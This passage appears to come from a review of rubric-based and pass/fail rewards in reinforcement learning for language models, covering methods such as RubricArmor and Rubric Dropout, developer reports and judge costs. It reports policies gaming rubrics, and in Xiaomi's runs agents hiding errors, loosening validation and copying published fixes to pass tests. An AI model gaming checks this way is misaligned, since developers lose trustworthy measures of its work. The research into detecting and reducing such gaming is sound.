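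This approach requires a developer to know the exploit in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds criteria during training. For each prompt, the method pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. A language model writes new criteria based on important differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and it is instructed to separate helpful answers from those that exploit the grading. After comparing eight pairs and removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria.

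A short proof motivates the idea. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The training update based on the rubric then differs from the ideal one by at most

S × W

where W is the total weight of the missing criteria and S is the typical size of the policy's gradient. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The proof assumes that the judge applies the existing criteria correctly and that the new ones belong to the true measure of quality, so it offers no protection against a badly chosen addition.

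Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics, and compared several ways of extending them. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to another model's:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
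| Rubric plus the same general requirements for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Rubric plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Rubric plus criteria drawn from pairs of answers | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The fixed rubric seemed to improve the model greatly on AlpacaEval, but the gain disappeared after adjustment for answer length. Adding criteria drawn from pairs of answers raised the unadjusted score by another 8.6 points and the length-adjusted score by 2.4. When the researchers took the comparison answers from the original model instead of the previous version, the adjusted score reached 31.5%. These results show that revised rubrics can produce better answers, but they don't measure how much the revisions reduced gaming.

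*DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to research agents, which search the web and must support each substantial claim with text they found. Rubrics written in advance are especially problematic here because they may miss relevant facts that emerge only during the search.

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one simple example, a rubric asks only for the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revision adds a check on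 the location.

*RubricArmor* also provides a comparison with *Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 method that refines rubrics to distinguish the best answers from merely good ones. This distinction becomes more important as training progresses, since most of the policy's answers already meet the easier criteria. The first column shows how often each kind of rubric identified the better of two answers. The others show AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for length, after training on 2,000 prompts:

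| Rubrics | Better answer identified | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| *RubricArmor* | 77.1% | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

Both methods helped the smallest policy most and made little difference to Qwen3-4B. The rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came more from better criteria than from longer lists. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. But the comparison comes from *RubricArmor* itself, which didn't track exploitation during training, so the better results after adjusting for length are only indirect evidence that the policies gamed the rubrics less.

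Another method, Rubric-ARM, trains the rubric writer and the judge together, alternating between them. The *RubricArmor* tests gave every method the same outside judge. With rubrics from Rubric-ARM's 8-billion-parameter writer, that judge identified the better answer 68.5% of the time, slightly less often than with rubrics written directly by a commercial model. On difficult chat questions, Rubric-ARM's rubrics did better, with 78.3% against 74.7%. Because the tests didn't use the judge trained alongside the writer, they are weak evidence of how well the two work together.

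### Dropping criteria and stopping early

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric's wording but leave out a random subset of its criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out. The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

The method makes the reward less predictable for an answer that relies on a single criterion. Let δ be the difference between an answer's verdict on a criterion and the group's average verdict, and w the criterion's weight. If each criterion has an independent probability f of being left out, the variance of the answer's lead over its group, before normalisation, is

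f(1 − f) × (w₁²δ₁² + … + w_k²δ_k²)

With half the criteria missing and all weights equal to 1, a lead of 1 from a single criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the same lead spread equally over four criteria has a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise should therefore slow the learning of narrow tricks more than the learning of broad improvements, though the paper presents this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

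The experiments used Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, checked answers to separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table gives its scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
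| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. The benefit also varied with the policy's size. The smallest policy gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were dropped. In a separate test with the largest policy, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse score late in training than using them all.

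Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, another can still reward the same trick. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Rubric Dropout* therefore also tests dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the late scores in both subjects and at every model size. Giving extra weight to criteria on which the answers differed had the opposite effect, with a late medical score of 27.0%.

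Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropping criteria. Policies trained on the full rubric had peak scores above the late scores of policies trained with dropout, by 1.1 points in medicine and 10.1 in science. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of early stopping, because it uses the same test scores to choose the best checkpoint and to evaluate it. Early stopping also requires developers to recognise the peak, which they can't do from the training reward.

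The usual solution is to check the policy periodically with a stronger judge, as Goel and colleagues did before choosing step 100 for their research-planning model. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

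Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Δ is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write, unaided, the kind of answer it would write if it could see the criteria. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, both peaks came in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising until near the end. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of Δ gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's. Using the training reward to decide when to stop gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below, so the practical benefit of Δ was small in these runs.

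This signal can detect when a policy stops learning the rubric, but not when the rubric itself is flawed. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving until near the end, yet the rubric-free judges rated the final model's answers a full point below the original model's.

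## What developers report from large training runs

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. Developers' technical reports describe runs on models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and they show which rewards companies choose when one run can cost millions of dollars. The reports are much weaker evidence that those choices were right, because developers typically change the data, the reward and the training software together, publish the run that worked, and don't test the same model with another reward. Mistral's account of the partial credit it tried and rejected is a rare exception.

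### Which tasks get which reward

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives one of the fullest descriptions of its rewards. It covers two models, the larger with 1.02 trillion parameters, and a training mix that was 68% coding. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), Mehta and Chen of Surge AI trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model separately on five kinds of task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *AgentOmnia* (2026) and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describe their rewards more briefly. The table also includes an earlier Surge AI run by Mehta and colleagues, from October 2026.

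| Report | When a program checks the result | When a judge model checks it |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Coding and security: pass/fail. Copying a visual design: similarity to the original | Office work: yes/no criteria, some of them checked by a program. Original designs: a rubric, then comparison within the group |
| Mehta and Chen | Coding: pass/fail | Charts: pass/fail. Instructions and documents: share of criteria met, plus a bonus for meeting all. Office tools: share of requirements met, with penalties |
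| Mehta and colleagues | Coding: share of checks passed, or 0 if existing behaviour breaks | – |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules or test cases | Rubrics |
| *AgentOmnia* | Pass/fail | A rubric, with the result turned into pass/fail |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Pass/fail, a tenth of the reward | A five-part rubric, nine tenths of the reward |

Two developers have moved from partial credit to pass/fail rewards for code. Xiaomi's first MiMo model, from 2025, sorted each problem's tests by difficulty and gave credit for each level. In the stricter of two versions, a program earned a level's credit only by passing every test at that level and at all easier ones. *MiMo-V2.6* starts from a pass/fail test result. In October, Surge AI rewarded the share of checks passed, but in November it rewarded only complete success. Neither developer reports comparing the two rewards on the same model. A plausible reason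 for the change is that stronger models succeed often enough to learn from pass/fail scores. The larger MiMo model already scored 58.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, before reinforcement learning, and 72.6% afterward.

For instructions, Mehta and Chen use a mixture. If c is the share of criteria that an answer meets, and a is 1 when it meets all of them and 0 otherwise, the reward is

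(c + 0.5a) / 1.5

With seven criteria, each of the first six that an answer meets adds about 0.10 and the seventh adds 0.43, so an answer that meets six gets 0.57 and one that meets all seven gets 1. Most of the difference between answers in a group comes from the bonus for meeting all seven, so this reward is closer to pass/fail than it looks.

Training with a mixed reward raised Mehta and Chen's model from 50.6% to 58.3% on AdvancedIF, the instruction-following benchmark from He et al. He et al. got a similar gain by rewarding only responses that met every criterion, but little gain when they averaged that pass/fail reward with the fraction of criteria met. The two projects used different models, data and judges, so Mehta and Chen's result shows only that a mixed reward can work.

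The reward for office tools falls to zero or below if the model changes something it should have left alone. After this training, the share of tasks in which the model broke at least one rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office work. Mehta and Chen trained another version on questions about documents, without such penalties. It also completed more of the AutomationBench tasks than before, but the share in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The penalties may not fully explain this difference, because the training tasks also differed, but the result fits the pattern in medicine, where rubrics that mostly rewarded what an answer included did little to discourage mistakes.

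*Qwen-AgentWorld* trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five aspects, for a total between 5 and 25. On some tasks a program also gives a score of 0 or 25, which the report describes as an objective anchor against reward hacking. If the nine-to-one ratio means that the judge's score is weighted 0.9 and the program's 0.1 in a sum, the anchor is fairly light. Failing the program's check would lower the reward by 2.5 points, and each extra point from the judge would add 0.9, so three extra points would more than make up for the failure.

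### Ranking answers that already pass

*MiMo-V2.6* doesn't stop at pass/fail for code. On some tasks that the model usually solves, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two rubric scores, one for the quality of the code and one for how the agent worked:

reward = test result × code score × behaviour score

A program that passes with rubric scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), while one that fails gets 0 regardless of its rubric scores. Like the graded repair score in *PreciseCoder*, this reward ranks passing programs, so it provides a training signal even when all the rollouts pass.

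For the other coding tasks, a judge ranks the passing rollouts in a group against one another. Xiaomi then moves some of the positive advantage from the worse ones to the better ones. Suppose two of four rollouts pass. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has −0.5. If the judge gives the passing rollouts quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become +0.67 and +0.33. Their total is still +1, and each failure stays at −0.5.

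Xiaomi tested this second method by training the smaller MiMo model on code with and without it. Without the ranking, the agent's runs grew rapidly longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. Audits also found that this model increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and added code in case a test needed it. With the ranking, the pass rate was still improving at step 52 and the number of turns stayed roughly constant. The judge also cancels the reward of runs it finds copying a leaked answer, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference.

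Xiaomi also had to protect its pass/fail tests from cheating. In early runs, agents sometimes installed a newer release of the package they were supposed to repair and copied the published fix. Xiaomi removed later versions from the project history, blocked network access and had a separate agent search the training environments for leaks until it found no more. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts during the final run, though this figure includes only cheating that the auditors detected.

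### Models that judge themselves

Moonshot AI was an early user of rubrics at large scale. During training, its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, released in July 2025, judged pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts against written rubrics. Moonshot AI also kept training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable results, to keep its judgments grounded in objective evidence.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar arrangement from 2026. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek had the policy itself judge responses against rubrics, instead of using the usual reward model, and used reinforcement learning to improve it at both responding and judging. The report says this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations, but gives no figures to support this. A policy and a judge that share parameters could also share blind spots. For example, the frozen copy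 that judged Goel and colleagues' research plans overlooked their rising cost and effort.

DeepSeek-V4's published scores can't settle whether rubric-based or pass/fail rewards work better. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning only to train specialist models, then trained the final model to imitate them, so the scores also depend on the imitation stage.

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, used partial credit for mathematical proofs. A judge model gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one that was sound overall but had small errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. A smaller part of the reward depended on how well the model assessed its own proof. NVIDIA largely reused this design in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), but dropped the self-assessment. It trained on 9,597 problems that the starting model had solved in one to three of four attempts. A pass/fail grade would probably have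 given a signal on most of those problems too, so the recipe is weak evidence on whether the 0.5 score helped.

NVIDIA's general-purpose models rely less on prompt-specific rubrics, even when a judge scores the answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training first on many tasks with verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, and finally on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers an earlier model, describes a preference stage in which a judge reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes reusing a judge of this kind from another Nemotron model.

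### Surge AI's run with partial credit

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The model had to change a real code repository in 1,000 of them and produce something in a command-line environment in the other 700. Training went through the tasks about once, in 108 steps of 16 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. A rollout that passed 3 of 12 requested checks earned 0.25, but one that passed all 12 and broke a single test of existing behaviour earned 0.

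| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Scores rose on all six benchmarks. Three of the intervals include zero, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001). The model also improved on programming tasks much longer than any in its training set, and it took a median of 98 steps on DeepSWE instead of 150.

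Mehta and colleagues didn't train the same model with a pass/fail reward, so their results don't show that partial credit caused these gains. The 1,700 new tasks might have produced a similar improvement with either reward.

How much partial credit could have helped depends on how hard the training tasks were. If the model had solved every task 31% of the time, its score on DeepSWE, only about 5% of groups of eight attempts would have provided no learning signal under a pass/fail reward. If it had solved every task 1.4% of the time, its score on Terminal-Bench 3, the share would have been about 89%. Mehta and colleagues don't report the success rate on the training tasks, so it isn't clear which figure is closer.

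The model's failures on DeepSWE before training suggest that partial credit could be informative there. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of failed runs kept all the existing behaviour intact. One task listed 20 requirements for a new feature. The model met nearly all of them but put two functions in the wrong place, so it passed 121 of 137 tests. Moving the functions would have completed the task. By contrast, a contest program that passes 84% of its tests with a method that is too slow may be much further from a solution.

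After training, the model was more likely to meet every stated requirement, and to test what the task required instead of what it had happened to build. Mehta and colleagues connect these habits to features of their tasks and reward, including the partial credit. But Mehta and Chen saw similar changes in November after training a different model with pass/fail rewards, so partial credit doesn't seem necessary to produce them.

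The October run improved more on the two benchmarks that both runs used, gaining 12.4 points on DeepSWE and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 4.7 and 6.3 in the November run. Neither run isolates the effect of partial credit, and comparing them does not either, because the model, training tasks, algorithm and agent software all changed between them.

### Rubrics in deployed search engines

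*From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent used rubrics to train Yuanbao Search, a deployed product that finds web pages and has a language model write an answer from them. For each query, three language models search the web and write answers, and another step extracts criteria for what a useful set of pages should contain. A model then reads the 15 pages that the existing system ranks highest and makes the criteria more specific. The finished rubric has weighted positive criteria and deductions for faults.

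The main result is an 8.52% improvement over the previous system. This figure is the share of comparisons the new system won minus the share it lost, not a measure of how much better its answers were. People compared the two systems' answers to 1,000 real queries without knowing which was which. For example, the new system could have won 30% of the comparisons, lost about 21.5% and tied the rest.

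Reinforcement learning on rubric scores probably accounts for only a small part of this. Lu and colleagues changed three stages of the search. On their own, the changes to finding candidate pages added 0.40%, those to ranking them added 3.94%, and those to choosing the final three to eight pages added 4.82%. The first two stages learned from labels that a smaller model assigned using the rubrics. Only the last stage used rubric scores directly as a reward, and supervised training accounted for most of its gain in the rated usefulness of the chosen pages, raising it from 9.45 to 9.70. Adding reinforcement learning, together with extra training on the best choice in each group, raised it to 9.73.

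The judge's preference matched a person's on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs of page sets when it had a rubric, and on 68.7% when it didn't. Weighting all criteria equally lowered agreement only to 79.0%, but removing the negative criteria lowered it to 72.8%. This supports the finding in medicine that category labels made little difference, and suggests that leaving out negative criteria is a more serious mistake than choosing imperfect weights.

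*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports another deployment, in the AI answers of WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. The old and new systems used the same underlying model. The rubric-trained version led to more searches, more time spent and more positive user behaviour, and it now serves all the traffic. WeChat keeps the size of the gains confidential. Time spent is also an ambiguous measure, because people may spend longer on a useful answer or on one that is hard to use.

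### A practitioner's rule of thumb

A developer with one or two processors faces the same choice with less room for failed runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives advice based on the symptoms of a failing run:

| Symptom | What to check first | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stays at zero | Whether rewards vary within groups, and whether the software extracts answers correctly | Partial credit |
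| The reward rises but test scores fall | Each part of the reward, and what the model is actually doing | Give the other credit only when the answer is correct |
| The reward is above zero but the model solves no more tasks | Whether the task is within the model's reach | Train on guidance from a stronger model |

Verma recommends trying supervised training before changing the reward. This advice is consistent with the controlled experiments on invented puzzles and Lua programs.

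The book's evidence comes from small runs on one or a few processors, where partial credit is more likely to be useful because small models fail more often. Verma also reports that *GDPO*'s separate normalisation of each reward failed in these runs, although it helped in NVIDIA's own tests. Such advice may therefore depend on the model and the task as much as on the reward.

### What rubrics and judges cost

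None of these developers reports how long an expert takes to write a rubric, so any cost estimate requires an assumption. If each rubric takes one hour and the expert earns $100 an hour, rubrics for 1,700 tasks, the size of Surge AI's October training set, would cost $170,000.

Each training step in *MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 prompts, and Xiaomi's charts of the run cover 30 steps. If every prompt were new and needed its own rubric, experts would have to write about 47,000 rubrics for a run of this size, at a cost of $4.7 million. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on all the reinforcement learning for its larger model. The cost of expert rubrics explains why most developers have models write them, or at least the first drafts. An expert's rubric can be reused in later runs, though, while a developer has to pay for judging every new answer.

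The number of judge calls depends on how much the judge reads at once. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one call for each criterion. Mehta and Chen did the same for documents but checked all the criteria of an instruction in a single call. Xiaomi's ranking method puts a whole group of rollouts in front of one judge. The table estimates the calls for a run with 1,568 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and ten criteria in every rubric:

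| The judge makes one call for each | Calls per step | Calls in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 250,880 | 7.5 million |
| Rollout | 25,088 | 750,000 |
| Group of rollouts | 1,568 | 47,000 |

Making fewer calls doesn't reduce computation proportionally, because a judge that reads a whole group must process much more text per call. *RubricEval* found that checking one criterion at a time also tends to be more accurate.

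The cost of judging a rollout varies widely. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded for medical answers, judging 750,000 answers would cost about $100,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $340 with Gemma 4 26B. Xiaomi's agent rollouts take longer to judge because they average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens and the judges can run code. Grading took 12.7% of the budget for Xiaomi's larger model, or about $330,000. If the run lasted 30 steps, grading cost about 44 cents per rollout, out of a total of $3.45 per rollout.

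Developers can also reduce the cost of judging by training a smaller model to do it. Lu and colleagues had a large model label 200,000 pairs of queries and pages, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those labels and used it to label millions more pairs. However, any mistake the smaller model has learned is repeated throughout the data it labels.
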